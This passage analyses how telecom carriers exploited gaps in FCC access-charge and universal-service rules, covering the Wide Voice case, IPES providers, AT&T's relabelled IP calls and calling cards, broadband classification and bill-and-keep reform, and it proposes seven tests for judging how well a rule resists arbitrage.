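The FCC's opponents reasonably asked whether long-distance carriers had passed on any of the savings from 2011. They asked for evidence, which the FCC refused to seek. The FCC said it expected some savings to reach customers because the long-distance market was competitive, but conceded that it could not precisely quantify the effects of past reforms. Silberman accepted this reasoning and called the proposed inquiry "a snare and a delusion". The court therefore relied on an untested prediction about prices when it upheld the rule.

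### Wide Voice

Wide Voice objected to the 2019 rule while the FCC was writing it. It then reorganised its business around a gap in the rule, as Paez (2023) describes in the opinion in *Wide Voice, LLC v. FCC*. David Erickson co-founded Wide Voice and also owned and ran Free Conferencing, a group of conference companies. From 2012 to 2019, Wide Voice mainly delivered calls to high-volume services, including Free Conferencing. These customers were "end users", the FCC's term for the people or firms that receive the calls.

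In 2019 Wide Voice stopped serving end users and became purely a tandem carrier. Calls to Free Conferencing now went from the long-distance carrier to Wide Voice and then through HD Carrier, an internet-voice company that Erickson also owned. Wide Voice argued that no company on this route met the definition. To protect innocent intermediaries, the FCC had limited the definition to carriers that served end users, and Wide Voice no longer served any. HD Carrier did have an end user, Free Conferencing, but the rule covered only telephone carriers and HD Carrier was an internet company.

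Many other carriers left the business because of the new charges. Free Conferencing moved their traffic to HD Carrier too, and enough calls passed through Wide Voice to cause congestion. Wide Voice's charges came to more than $5 million a year.

AT&T and Verizon complained to the FCC informally in April 2020 and formally in January 2021. In June 2021, as Drickey (2021), in *FCC Orders Carrier To Repay AT&T, Verizon For Juicing Traffic*, reported, the FCC ordered Wide Voice to repay millions of dollars. It also barred Wide Voice from billing the two companies for the traffic in dispute. It did not decide whether Wide Voice had broken the 2019 rule. Instead it relied on section 201(b) of the Communications Act, which requires carriers' charges and practices to be "just and reasonable", and found three violations:

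- Wide Voice had restructured its business so that it could bill charges it could not otherwise have billed.
- It had deliberately caused congestion to push the long-distance carriers into commercial deals that included those charges.
- It had declared a new point for handing over calls, for the same purpose and without any net public benefit.

The FCC called the restructuring a sham. It pointed out that Erickson had created the trust that controlled Wide Voice, that the company's chief executive had an email address at Free Conferencing, and that some of the companies shared customers and support staff.

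Wide Voice asked the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit to set the order aside, arguing that the FCC could not punish a company that had broken no rule. It said it had changed its business to comply, as the FCC had encouraged carriers to do, and that earlier sham cases had involved newly created companies without a real business. The court ruled against it in March 2023. Judge Paez wrote that the FCC did not have to write a separate rule against evading each of its rules, and that the earlier cases had depended on the artificial way carriers got round the rules, with or without shell companies. The court also rejected Wide Voice's claim that it had received no fair warning, because the company had taken part in the 2019 proceeding and knew what the FCC was trying to prevent.

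The judges deferred under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, to the FCC's reading of the statute on whether the agency could act when no rule had been broken. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024. The Court left in place earlier rulings that had relied on *Chevron*, but a court facing a new dispute of this kind would have to decide for itself what the statute means.

### The 2023 rule and what followed

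Other firms used the same gap. The FCC calls companies such as HD Carrier Internet Protocol Enabled Service (IPES) providers. Some local carriers reclassified their own telephone numbers as IPES numbers, then argued that the 2019 rule did not cover calls to them. *Updating the Intercarrier Compensation Regime To Eliminate Access Arbitrage* (Federal Register, 2023), which contains the FCC's next order, records AT&T's estimate that it was delivering about 400 million minutes a month to IPES providers, roughly twice as many as before the 2019 order. Verizon said that access stimulation had only "changed form".

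AT&T's figure covers all the traffic it delivered to these providers, and ordinary customers were also moving to internet calling. The doubling is therefore consistent with large-scale evasion but doesn't measure how much of the traffic was stimulated. The FCC said the record "strongly suggests" that some providers had chosen to exploit the gap.

In April 2023 the FCC extended the 3:1 test to IPES providers with a revenue-sharing agreement and the 6:1 test to those without one. It left out the 10:1 test because these companies had little in common with small rural incumbents. If a provider meets either test, an intermediary may not bill long-distance carriers its standard regulated charges for tandem switching or transport on calls to that provider. The intermediary may bill the provider instead, and the provider may in turn bill its conference company. Each provider must calculate its own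 ratios and notify the FCC and the affected companies if it meets a test.

HD Carrier objected that long-distance carriers could now refuse to pay by alleging that some company further along the route was stimulating traffic. The FCC found nothing to support this. At the meeting, Commissioner Nathan Simington compared the task to hitting targets that keep popping up and said "we have to keep whacking," according to Telecompetitor's *A Hard Practice to Prevent*.

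Neither the FCC nor the long-distance carriers appear to have published a cost estimate for the years after 2023 to compare with the earlier ones, so it is unclear whether the traffic shrank or moved to another route.

The FCC added a check when internet-voice companies apply for telephone numbers. An FCC draft order proposed that companies seeking numbers directly from the numbering authorities certify that they comply with the access stimulation rules, disclose their owners, and keep that information current. Ownership was central to the Wide Voice case, and the FCC was able to establish it only after AT&T and Verizon complained.

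Some access charges remain. Until the FCC moves them to bill-and-keep, an intermediary can still bill long-distance carriers for calls to any company whose traffic does not meet the tests.

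## Relabelling a phone service to escape its rules

Carriers in the conference-call business wanted to collect access charges, which long-distance carriers had to pay. Some long-distance carriers tried to avoid paying by arguing that their service was no longer legally a telephone service. They relied on a distinction the FCC had drawn when businesses began connecting computers to telephone lines.

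### The 1983 exemption

According to the FCC's 2004 order on AT&T's internet-routed calls, the agency developed the distinction between basic and enhanced services in a series of proceedings that began in 1966. A basic service carries information between two points without a net change in its form or content. An enhanced service adds data processing, or lets the customer interact with stored information such as a database. The FCC regulated companies that sold basic services as common carriers, whose duties included charging reasonable rates. It left enhanced services largely alone because the market was competitive and easy to enter. Congress wrote much the same division into the 1996 Act, calling the basic kind "telecommunications service" and the enhanced kind "information service."

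The "enhanced service" label came to matter much more when the FCC created access charges in 1983. Enhanced service providers reached their customers over ordinary business lines, which cost far less than the connections long-distance carriers used. In *MTS and WATS Market Structure* (1983), the FCC decided not to impose full access charges on these providers immediately, because what they paid to use local networks could have risen as much as tenfold and some might not have survived. The agency also had no reliable way to detect everyone who used local lines for interstate traffic.

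The FCC foresaw what would follow, warning that a reseller of long-distance service could switch to "an enhanced form of operation" or "disguise itself as a private user". As a stopgap, it put a flat surcharge on private lines, which large companies leased to connect their offices and which could also feed long-distance calls into the local network. The FCC guessed that 80 percent of these lines fed calls in this way and that 8 percent of the traffic on them was interstate, or 6.4 percent of all private-line use. A carrier would have paid roughly $400 to $500 a month in access charges on such a line, and the FCC applied the 6.4 percent to that amount to set a surcharge of $25. A reseller that passed as a private user could therefore cut its access charges by more than 90 percent.

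The exemption for enhanced services was meant to be temporary, and in 1987 the FCC proposed to end it. Most of the big local carriers agreed, as did several state officials, who said that other telephone users were covering costs that enhanced providers should bear. CompuServe and other providers replied that access charges would raise prices and hold back a young industry. The FCC kept the exemption in *Amendments of Part 69* (1988) because a court had just let the Bell companies into part of the market and new rules on connecting to their networks were on the way. It closed the proceeding but said it could return to the question later. Internet providers inherited the exemption in the 1990s, an outcome that Next TV's *Dial-Up 'Subsidy'* said the FCC had reached "almost by accident".

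### AT&T's calls over internet protocol

AT&T's customers dialled 1 and then the number from an ordinary telephone. AT&T paid the caller's local carrier the usual access charge, converted the call to internet protocol (IP) format, and carried it over its internet backbone. It then converted the call back and delivered it to the other local carrier over local business lines instead of the trunks normally used for long-distance calls. This let AT&T pay a local rate instead of a second access charge. Customers got the same service at the same price and could not choose which calls went this way.

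AT&T could cite the FCC's statements in its defence. In 1998 the agency told Congress that such calls looked like telecommunications services, but declined to rule on them. U S West, a local carrier, asked for a ruling in 1999 and withdrew its petition two years later without an answer. In 2001 the FCC wrote that IP telephony was exempt from access charges, but did not make clear which kinds it meant. AT&T petitioned for confirmation in October 2002. SBC, which was owed some of the money, said in Converge Digest's *SBC Applauds FCC Ruling on Internet Telephony Charges* (2004) that AT&T had stopped paying two years before the decision.

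SBC estimated that long-distance companies could owe between $250 million and $450 million, according to a press report in the mailing-list archive of Internet2 (2004), a university networking consortium. Sprint and WorldCom said they already paid access fees on their IP calls. Much more than these arrears was at risk. According to Channel Futures' *FCC Under Pressure on VoIP*, AT&T said it paid the Bell companies about $9 billion a year in access fees, and any carrier could have followed its example of avoiding fees on IP calls.

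The FCC ruled against AT&T in April 2004, 18 months after the petition. It held that a long-distance service was a telecommunications service, and owed access charges, if it met three conditions:

- Customers used ordinary telephones.
- Calls began and ended on the public telephone network.
- The call underwent no net change of format, and IP gave the customer no added features.

The agency reasoned that an exemption would lead carriers to convert calls to IP "no matter how briefly" just to escape the charges. The ruling applied regardless of how many companies handled the IP portion, so carriers could not avoid the charges by splitting the route among them. Carriers later inserted IPES providers into conference-call routes to exploit a definition that lacked this safeguard.

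The FCC left the courts to decide whether AT&T owed charges for past calls. They would have to consider whether a carrier had reasonably relied on the agency's earlier statements. SBC sued for at least $141 million, and Qwest, which had taken over U S West, also sued.

### An advertisement inside a phone card

AT&T's other relabelling concerned both access charges and contributions to the universal service fund, which subsidises telephone service in remote areas and for poor households, internet connections for schools and libraries, and rural telemedicine. Carriers that provide interstate telecommunications services must contribute a percentage of their interstate and international revenue from customers. Providers of information services are exempt, so the same label that removed an access charge could remove this contribution too.

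The buyer of a prepaid calling card gets a fixed number of minutes. To make a call, they dial a toll-free number to reach a switching centre, enter a code and then dial the person they want. In 1994 AT&T began selling an "enhanced" card that made callers listen to a message, usually an advertisement from the shop that sold the card, before they could dial. AT&T argued that the message made the card an information service. It also argued that the message split each call in two, one from the caller to the switching centre and one from there to the person called. If the centre was in another state, AT&T said, a call between two neighbours was interstate and escaped the higher in-state access charges.

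The FCC (2005) quoted a securities filing in which AT&T reported that this had saved it $160 million in universal service contributions since 1999 and $340 million in access charges on in-state calls since November 2002. The access savings came to roughly $170 million a year.

AT&T asked the FCC for a ruling in May 2003, during a dispute with Alaska's regulator over unpaid charges. The FCC rejected both of AT&T's arguments in February 2005, in *AT&T Corp. Petition for Declaratory Ruling Regarding Enhanced Prepaid Calling Card Services* (2005). It reasoned that AT&T could not be offering customers an information service when the packaging did not mention the advertisements and nobody bought the card to hear them. AT&T had cited an earlier case, Talking Yellow Pages, in which the FCC had exempted a service that played recorded advertisements. Callers to that service chose which category to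 hear, but AT&T's customers had no choice. The FCC also rejected the argument that each call was two calls, saying that the advertisement mattered no more than the phrase "Thank you for using AT&T".

AT&T warned that soldiers and low-income households would pay more. The FCC noted that in-state charges would have little effect on the cost of the cards because most calls made with them crossed state lines. It also noted that other carriers paid the charges and still sold cards at competitive prices. The FCC ordered AT&T to correct its contribution forms for the whole period and pay what it owed.

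AT&T conceded that the classification was reasonable and appealed only the back payments. In the D.C. Circuit's *American Telephone and Telegraph Company v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006), Judge Randolph found no settled rule that the company could have relied on. He wrote that it had "assumed the risk of an adverse Commission decision" by deciding not to contribute without first asking the Commission.

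Three months before the FCC's ruling, AT&T had asked it to approve two more cards. One gave callers a menu of options, such as hearing about a shop's special offers, and the other carried calls partly over IP. The FCC put these into a separate proceeding. In May 2005, having lost on the original card, AT&T asked the agency to collect universal service contributions from every calling-card company, however it classified the cards.

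The FCC's *Regulation of Prepaid Calling Card Services* (2006) held that both new cards were telecommunications services. A menu card let callers check sports scores or make telephone calls, but the two features were unrelated, and selling them on one card did not change what the telephone call was. The FCC applied the ruling to past calls on the IP cards but exempted past calls on the menu cards because the law had been unclear. Qwest, which wanted its access charges, challenged the exemption and won in *Qwest Svcs Corp v. FCC* (2007), where Judge Williams of the D.C. Circuit wrote that clarifying unclear law and applying it to past conduct is a routine part of deciding cases.

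The 2006 order also required calling-card companies to report each quarter, to the carriers that transported their calls, what share of the traffic was interstate. If a company failed to report, the carrier could treat half of its traffic as interstate. An officer had to certify to the FCC, under penalty of perjury, both the traffic figures and the interstate share of the company's revenue. A higher interstate share of traffic reduced access charges, while a higher interstate share of revenue increased universal service contributions, so a company that exaggerated one figure would have to explain why the other did not match.

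### Internet telephony and the safe harbors

AT&T had changed only the middle of an ordinary call, but Vonage, which began selling internet telephony in 2002, changed the customer's end. Subscribers plugged a telephone into an adapter on their broadband connection and could use it anywhere with broadband. They could also choose an area code unrelated to where they lived, so the telephone number no longer showed whether a call was local.

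The FCC opened a general proceeding on internet services in February 2004 and asked which telephone duties should apply to them, including access charges and universal service. It never decided how to classify internet phone services like Vonage's. In November 2004 it stopped Minnesota from regulating Vonage as a telephone company, because nobody could reliably separate Vonage's in-state calls from its interstate calls. In 2005 the FCC required such services to connect emergency calls, and in June 2006 it made them contribute to universal service, using a provision of the 1996 Act that lets it collect from other providers of interstate telecommunications when the public interest requires it. The D.C. Circuit upheld the contribution duty in 2007.

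Vonage then had to report how much of its revenue was interstate, which it could not easily measure. Mobile companies had faced the same problem for years, because a caller might cross a state line during a call. The FCC had given them a safe harbor, a percentage they could report without having to measure their own share or defend the figure. It now raised that percentage and set a much higher one for internet telephony, based on the interstate share of traditional carriers' long-distance revenue. The table shows how much of a $40 monthly bill counted as interstate under each percentage, and the resulting payment at an illustrative contribution rate of 10 percent.

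| Service and year | Share treated as interstate | Revenue counted | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile, 1998 | 15% | $6.00 | $0.60 |
| Mobile, 2002 | 28.5% | $11.40 | $1.14 |
| Mobile, 2006 | 37.1% | $14.84 | $1.48 |
| Internet telephony, 2006 | 64.9% | $25.96 | $2.60 |

A company could report either the safe harbor percentage or its own figures, so the safe harbor favoured companies with the most interstate traffic. If 50 percent of a mobile company's revenue was interstate in 2002, reporting the safe harbor's 28.5 percent saved it 86 cents a month on each $40 bill. A company whose true share was 20 percent could measure its traffic and report that. The fund therefore received too little from the first company and nothing extra from the second. The FCC could reduce the loss by raising the percentage, as it did twice, but a higher percentage also pushed more companies to measure their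 traffic.

The FCC had a different kind of safe harbor for companies that bundled telephone service with other products. Suppose a telephone plan costs $30 on its own, voicemail costs $10, and the two together cost $32. The company could report either the full $32 or the plan's separate price of $30 as telephone revenue. If it used another method, it had to defend that method in an audit, so it was risky to assign the whole discount to the telephone plan and report $22.

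The FCC took longer to decide whether internet telephone companies owed access charges. Some of the companies maintained that they owed none, and local carriers disagreed. The FCC's list of proceedings shows petitions on the question still arriving in December 2007 and January 2008. The agency answered in the Connect America Fund order of October 2011. Telecompetitor's *FCC Connect America Fund Order Clarifies Inter-Carrier Compensation, VoIP* reports that internet calls that began or ended on the telephone network would incur access charges, but at the interstate rate even when both parties were in the same state.

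Small local carriers saw a new opening for arbitrage, since a long-distance carrier could pay less by describing ordinary in-state calls as internet calls. The FCC expected carriers to agree by contract on the share of traffic that was internet calls. If they did not, a local carrier could assume that this share equalled the share of the state's customers who subscribed to internet telephone service. The opening did not last long, because the same order lowered in-state charges for completing calls to interstate levels by July 2013.

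### Phantom traffic

Some companies hid where a call came from instead of arguing about what kind of call it was. A local carrier uses the caller's number, which is sent with the call, to work out what to bill. If a company along the route deletes or replaces that number, the local carrier cannot tell whether the call is local, in-state or interstate, and may not know whom to bill. The industry called this phantom traffic.

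Prepaid cards had already raised a similar problem, because the switching centre's number could replace the caller's and make an in-state call look interstate. The 2006 order banned that substitution. The 2011 order also required internet telephone companies to pass on the caller's number, since some had altered call data, arguing that they owed no access charges anyway. Where several companies handled a call, the FCC held liable the one that had removed or failed to supply the information, but the local carrier at the end of the route still had to work out which company that was.

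Frieden's *Regulatory Arbitrage Strategies and Tactics in Telecommunications* (2003), written while several states were investigating MCI's call routing, described a "fuzzy line" between finding the cheapest lawful route and deceiving other carriers about a call's origin. Stripping the data that shows where a call came from is deception. AT&T, by contrast, had told the FCC exactly how its calls travelled and what its cards did, although it stopped paying before the FCC answered.

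### Whether the old category still fitted

The commissioners who ruled against AT&T had little doubt that it was evading its obligations. Powell wrote in 2004 that universal service would collapse if "dropping a little IP in the network" could free a carrier from its duties. In his statement on the calling cards, *Statement of Chairman Michael K. Powell* (2005), he accused companies of "misdirection or word games". The facts of both cases support him, since customers got nothing new and AT&T's own disclosures showed what it had gained.

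AT&T said in Converge Digest that the 2004 ruling would make any company with an IP network think twice before innovating in reliance on FCC policy. That was a weak defence of a service whose customers noticed no difference, but the complaint about the rules themselves was stronger. Frieden argued that the cost of completing a call hardly depended on its origin or the kind of company that sent it, and that regulators should stop treating calls differently on those grounds unless they had compelling reasons. The FCC partly agreed, acknowledging in a footnote to the 2004 order that local calls used the same switches in the same way as AT&T's calls but incurred no access charge. Commissioner Copps, who voted for the order, called the system "an open invitation for abuse".

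Commissioner Abernathy thought the payment system needed an overhaul, but that carriers had to follow it until the FCC changed it and could not rewrite it by "self-help". Her reasoning settles who should have paid in the AT&T cases. It works less well for Vonage, whose service differed from the one the rules described, and which could not have measured its in-state traffic the way it was expected to under the rules.

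The categories also distorted carriers' technical choices, both toward and away from newer technology. In 2004 the FCC worried that an exemption would make carriers adopt IP merely to avoid charges. In its February 2026 proposal, it suggested that the remaining payments between carriers may be partly why some still use older equipment.

### Broadband changes class

With broadband, the label itself was the goal. In March 2002 the FCC classified internet access over cable as an information service. Nearly every subscriber used the system that translates website names into network addresses, and the agency reasoned that customers bought this processing and the transmission as a single product. The Supreme Court deferred to that reading in the *Brand X* case in 2005, and the FCC then gave broadband over telephone lines the same label.

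The dispute soon moved from payments to net neutrality, the principle that an internet provider should not block or slow lawful traffic or favour companies that pay. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit struck down the FCC's main net neutrality rules because they treated broadband companies as common carriers, which the agency's own classification did not allow. The classification then changed four times in ten years:

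- In 2015 the FCC made broadband a telecommunications service, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the change in 2016.
- In 2017, under a new administration, it made broadband an information service again. The D.C. Circuit upheld most of that order in 2019.
- In April 2024 it restored the 2015 label.
- On January 2, 2025, the Sixth Circuit struck down the 2024 order and held that broadband is an information service.

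Each of the FCC's three votes was 3 to 2 along party lines. The commission's membership had changed much more than the product had. In the telephone cases companies had relabelled their own services, but here the regulator changed the label, and companies and advocacy groups sued each time to restore the previous one.

In 2015 the FCC tried to reduce the consequences of the label by waiving parts of the Communications Act. It declined to regulate broadband prices or require universal service contributions from broadband revenue. Opponents sued anyway, partly because a later commission could withdraw the waivers while keeping the label. The EU also attaches a set of duties to a single label, "general-purpose AI model".

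While courts deferred to the FCC's reading of the statute, either label could survive review, and a new administration could reopen the question. That deference ended when the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, and the Sixth Circuit then interpreted the 1996 definitions itself. It concluded that internet providers offer an information service because they offer at least the capability to retrieve information over telecommunications. The FCC can no longer change the label just by adopting another reasonable reading. Under the Sixth Circuit's reading, restoring the telecommunications label would take a contrary Supreme Court ruling or a new law from Congress.

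## Which rule designs ended a scheme and which moved it

The FCC's 2011 order on access charges was close to an experiment. The agency began cutting the charge for the final switch on a call's route to zero, but left in place many of the charges for carrying the call to that switch. In 2019 the FCC reported that charges for the final switch were "no longer driving access stimulation". Cutting that charge had moved the schemes to the charges that remained. The same kinds of carrier and conference company took part before and after, so falling traffic or new technology cannot easily explain why the schemes stopped relying on one charge but continued to use the others.

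### Bill-and-keep

Under bill-and-keep, carriers charge their own customers, with public subsidy where those customers cannot cover the cost. The small Iowa carrier that earned $60,000 a month from conference calls at half a cent a minute would receive nothing from long-distance carriers, so extra minutes would add work but no income. To earn money from the calls, it would have to charge the conference company, which could move to a cheaper carrier.

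Access charges had rested on the idea that the caller causes the call, so the caller's side should pay for it. The FCC reasoned in 2011 that both sides benefit, because people who gained nothing from incoming calls would stop answering them. It also put the extra cost of completing a call at "very nearly zero", so regulators would spend more working out the right rate than the rate was worth. Mobile companies had long exchanged calls largely without charging each other.

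The 2011 order made bill-and-keep the eventual system for all telephone traffic but set dates for moving only some charges to it. The FCC started with charges for completing calls, where it saw the worst abuse, and capped most of the others. It also created a fund to replace part of the income that incumbent local carriers lost.

Carriers then had a reason to make more of the route count as work that still earned a fee. In 2019 the FCC described two ways of doing this. In "daisy chaining", a company adds unnecessary equipment so that some of its work counts as tandem switching. In "mileage pumping", a local carrier moves the point where it accepts calls farther from its switch, because transport charges rise with distance. The FCC saw little sign of either practice outside access stimulation and wrote no separate rule against them. It expected both to stop once the carrier that attracted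 the calls had to pay for the route.

Toll-free numbers created the same incentive in reverse. The business that owns an 800 number pays for the call, and its provider pays the caller's carrier, so a carrier can earn more by sending calls to 800 numbers. In 2020 the FCC began a three-year move to bill-and-keep for the charge at the caller's local switch. It merged tandem switching and transport into one charge, capped at $0.001 per minute. It also capped the fee for the database lookup that finds the number's provider at $0.0002 and allowed only one lookup charge per call. At these caps, a million one-minute calls could still earn the companies along the route $1,200.

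The FCC kept the toll-free tandem charge because some intermediaries only pass calls between other carriers and have no customers to bill. Under bill-and-keep, such a company earns nothing unless one of those carriers hires it. In its February 2026 proposal, the agency expects local carriers to hire these intermediaries under contract and recover the cost from their own subscribers.

That proposal would bring the remaining charges to zero. The FCC would first freeze the few in-state charges that it has never capped. Starting with the next annual rate filing, it would then cut every remaining charge in three yearly steps of 33, 33 and 34 percent of its starting level. A charge of half a cent would fall to 0.335 cents, then 0.17 cents, then nothing. In 2011 the FCC gave small rural carriers a longer timetable than large ones. It now proposes one timetable for everyone, since separate ones could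 give carriers new differences to exploit. The published proposal (FCC, 2026) set deadlines of May 26 for comments and June 22 for replies.

Even under bill-and-keep, where carriers charge each other nothing, the rules must define the "network edge", the point where one carrier stops paying to carry a call and the other starts. If a carrier could put its edge somewhere remote, other carriers would have to haul calls there at their own expense, which would be like mileage pumping except that they would bear the cost directly instead of being billed for it. The FCC has asked who should define the edge and where it should lie. NTCA (2026), the rural carriers' association, wants the states to decide, with the existing handover points as the default. It argues that the Tenth Circuit federal appeals court upheld the 2011 reform in significant part because the FCC left this decision to the states.

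Arbitrage could also move to transit, whose price the FCC does not regulate. Transit does the same work as tandem switching, but for calls that do not incur access charges. The FCC's 2026 proposal would include transit rates in the two-year reduction, but the agency also asks whether it needs to regulate transit at all.

### Seven tests for a rule

The payoff test, drawn from the 2011 schedule, is whether a rule removes the gain from arbitrage. A lower rate may not, because a firm can make up the difference in volume. In 2019 a group of competitive carriers proposed a uniform rate for stimulated calls. The FCC refused, saying that its earlier caps had reduced the cost of arbitrage without eliminating it and that any such rate would give these carriers "a protected revenue stream".

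The control test is whether the duty falls on whoever makes the choice. It comes from the 2019 order, which made access-stimulating carriers pay for the routes they chose.

The 2023 order is weaker on control. An IPES provider that stimulates traffic may pay the intermediary but does not have to. Bandwidth, a communications company, wanted payment to be mandatory. The FCC declined, citing differences in how it regulates telephone carriers and internet-voice companies, and let the companies decide among themselves who would pay, as long as they did not pass the charge to the long-distance carrier. If the provider uses numbers supplied by a local carrier, that carrier is responsible for the traffic, even if it can see little of it. The FCC thought this fair because the carrier had chosen to supply the numbers and could write protections into its contract.

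The function test comes from the 2023 order. A rule passes if it covers anyone who does the job, whatever their label. In 2019 the FCC defined intermediaries by what they did, as "any entity" handling the call between the long-distance carrier and the access stimulator. But it defined the stimulator by type, as a local carrier, and firms put an internet-voice company in that role instead. USTelecom, an industry association, told the agency that the new scheme differed from the old mainly in "the regulatory classification of the entities in the call stream".

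In 2023 the FCC extended the rule to IPES providers. It also defined the place where such a provider receives calls, because AT&T feared that a provider might claim to have no exchange at which to count them. It warned that charges for the same work would count "even if they are offered under different names". But the definition still lists the types of company it covers, and large incumbents under price caps are not among them. Teliax wanted these incumbents to report their ratios too, but the FCC said it had no evidence that any of them stimulated traffic.

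The test of no removable element is whether a firm can escape by dropping one part of a definition. It comes from the 2011 definition, which the FCC widened in 2019. For a competitive carrier, the two versions were:

- 2011: a revenue-sharing agreement AND (a 3:1 ratio OR doubled traffic)
- 2019: [a revenue-sharing agreement AND (a 3:1 ratio OR doubled traffic)] OR a 6:1 ratio

A carrier that received 20 minutes for every one it sent could escape the 2011 definition by ending its agreement. Under the 2019 version it would also have to get below 6:1, which means losing more than 70 percent of its incoming minutes or finding many more outgoing ones. When a definition joins its conditions with "or" instead of "and", a firm has to fail all of them to escape, rather than just one. But the 2019 version covered only carriers that served end users, and Wide Voice escaped it by ceasing to serve any.

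A firm can also lower its ratio by combining traffic from several exchanges. Suppose one of its exchanges receives 12 million minutes and sends 500,000, a ratio of 24:1, while another receives and sends 3 million. Together they receive 15 million and send 3.5 million, or about 4.3:1, which is below the limit. Some companies asked the FCC to let them count by state or across a whole network. In 2023 the FCC refused because combined counts would make traffic easier to manipulate, and it required a separate count at each exchange.

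The presumption test is whether a number shifts the burden of proof and allows rebuttal. It comes from the 2001 order on dial-up calls, which set a 3:1 ratio that either side could rebut. Under the 2019 ratios, by contrast, a carrier above the line falls within the definition, though it can try to show that it complies with the rules or ask for a waiver, for instance if it serves a busy call centre or a natural disaster causes a surge in calls. A long-distance carrier that suspects a local carrier with a 5:1 ratio has no matching right to rebut the number, and has to prove that a revenue-sharing agreement exists or complain under a more general rule.

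A rule passes the outside evidence test if someone other than the regulated firm can check the number. In 2019 the FCC encouraged carriers to police one another, since long-distance carriers and intermediaries had traffic data of their own. But each sees only the calls it handles, and the ratio includes all calls. Companies could also lend telephone numbers to one another, which made it hard to tell whose calls to add up. The 2023 order assigns every call to the company that received the number directly from the numbering authorities, and a public routing database lists those assignments. The company still calculates its own ratio, because only it has all the data. Outsiders can notice a suspicious pattern and complain, but they cannot reproduce the full count.

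The backstop test is whether the regulator can act under a general standard before it has a new rule. The FCC did this under the "just and reasonable" standard in section 201(b), against Farmers and Merchants in 2009, before the first general rule on access stimulation, and against Wide Voice in 2021.

A regulator might need such a power because specific rules are slow to catch carriers that change where calls are delivered. Evidence before the FCC suggested that carriers could relocate stimulated traffic in "days, if not hours". In 2019 AT&T warned that local carriers and their affiliates would build switches in remote places and make long-distance carriers deliver calls there. The FCC called this hypothetical and wrote no rule. Two years later it found that Wide Voice had acted unreasonably by, among other things, declaring a new handover point. The 2026 proposal would end most advance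 price regulation but keep the general standard and the right to complain under it.

The table sets the four orders against the tests.

| Test | 2001: dial-up calls | 2011: access charges | 2019: access stimulation | 2023: IPES providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | Mostly: low rate cap, and a limit on paid minutes until 2004 | Partly: zero for the final switch, but many other charges remained | Yes, for carriers that meet the definition | Mostly: intermediaries cannot bill long-distance carriers |
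| Control | Partly: carriers had to recover any further costs from their own customers | No: long-distance carriers still paid for the route | Yes: the carrier that chooses the route pays | Partly: the provider may pay but need not |
| Function | Mostly: the order covered a type of call, whoever the customer was | No: only some types of local carrier | No: only some types of local carrier | Mostly: adds IPES providers, omits price-cap carriers |
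| No removable element | Yes: a single ratio | No: a carrier could end its agreement | Partly: a carrier could stop serving end users | Mostly: separate count at each exchange |
| Presumption | Yes: either side could rebut | Partly: a carrier could show that it complied | Partly: the same, or a waiver | Partly: as in 2019 |
| Outside evidence | Yes: both carriers could count the minutes | Partly: ratios, but not private agreements | Partly: each payer saw its own calls | Mostly: public records show whose numbers they are |
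| Backstop | Weak: courts accepted the legal basis only in 2010 | Yes | Yes: used against Wide Voice | Yes |
| What followed | Payments fell, and then broadband replaced dial-up | Estimated cost fell, and schemes moved to other charges | Many carriers left, and traffic moved to IPES providers | No published estimate |

### How much the record can prove

The tests fit these four orders partly because they were derived from them. The orders are not independent cases, since one agency wrote all of them under one statute and some of the same companies appear in proceedings years apart. The FCC learned of schemes mainly from the companies that were billed, so the record probably omits schemes that billed no one. As a result, outside evidence may look easier to obtain than it usually is.

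Besides the doubts about the industry's cost estimates, it would be hard to tell how much of any fall in stimulated traffic since 2020 to credit to the FCC. Free apps could explain some of it, since Zoom, Google Meet and WhatsApp now offer group calls at little or no extra cost, which was the appeal of the free conference lines. Ordinary telephone traffic was also shrinking. The FCC reports that incumbent carriers held more than 99 percent of the local voice market in 1996 and a quarter of fixed lines by June 2024, and that 78.7 percent of adults lived in mobile-only households by the end of 2024. This decline is a weaker explanation than the apps, because people can dial a conference number from a mobile phone.

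The evidence is stronger for some tests than for others. The comparison between charges within the 2011 order supports the payoff test. Documented escapes support the function and removable-element tests, because firms ended agreements after 2011 and changed the type of company on the route after 2019. The best evidence for the control test is that competitive carriers ended deals with conference companies soon after the 2019 order made the carriers pay. The presumption and outside-evidence tests rest mostly on argument, since no scheme in the record clearly survived because a rule lacked one of them.

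### What the remedies cost

Ending payments between carriers takes income from rural companies as well as from arbitrageurs. NTCA estimates that the 2026 proposal would cost small rural incumbents $67 million a year in access charges. The FCC also suggests phasing out the replacement fund it created in 2011, which pays these companies about $323 million a year. NTCA estimates that the smallest companies, those with fewer than 500 lines, would have to recover an average of up to $345 more per line each year from customers, or $490 if only telephone lines bear the cost. For a few companies, the increase could reach several thousand dollars per line.

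These carriers serve an average of seven locations per square mile, so they have few customers to share the cost of a line. NTCA does not dispute that an extra call costs little, but it argues that the charges also help pay for the network and that federal law promises rural customers rates reasonably comparable to urban ones. It also rejects the FCC's suggestion that the payments keep carriers on old equipment, saying that nearly 90 percent of its members already have internet-based switching. The FCC points out that carriers have known since 2011 that the charges would end.

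The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, wants the FCC to go further. ITIF's *Comments to FCC Regarding Reforming Legacy Rules for an All-IP Future* calls for a quick end to the payments and the fund, and for safeguards against other subsidy programmes growing to replace them. It cites the rural carriers' own figure of $165 a month for service without federal support, which it says is more than any satellite broadband costs. ITIF would give poor households vouchers and let rural companies compete at market prices.

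About 83 percent of the money at stake in NTCA's estimate comes from the fund, and the history of arbitrage is not a reason to abolish it. The fund's formula starts from past revenue and reduces it each year, so a carrier cannot collect more by attracting calls. The FCC could end the per-minute charges and keep the fund, as NTCA asks, without recreating the incentive that led to access stimulation. ITIF's objection is mainly about a separate question, whether rural telephone companies deserve the subsidy when satellites can serve the same homes.

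Ratios have a different drawback, because they can catch firms that have done nothing wrong. The FCC therefore gave small rural incumbents a looser 10:1 test, which applies only to those with at least 500,000 minutes a month. That minimum also limits how much a scheme could earn without triggering the test. At an illustrative half a cent a minute, an exchange just under the minimum would bring in less than $2,500 a month, whatever its ratio.

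Competitive carriers argued that the 2019 order would take their property without compensation by turning their main source of income into a cost within 45 days. Three of them and three conference companies submitted declarations that the order would destroy their businesses. The FCC answered that in these declarations the companies had not examined alternatives such as charging customers, selling advertising or choosing a cheaper route. It added that after years of FCC action against access stimulation, no carrier could reasonably have expected the income to last.

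## How AI rules count training compute

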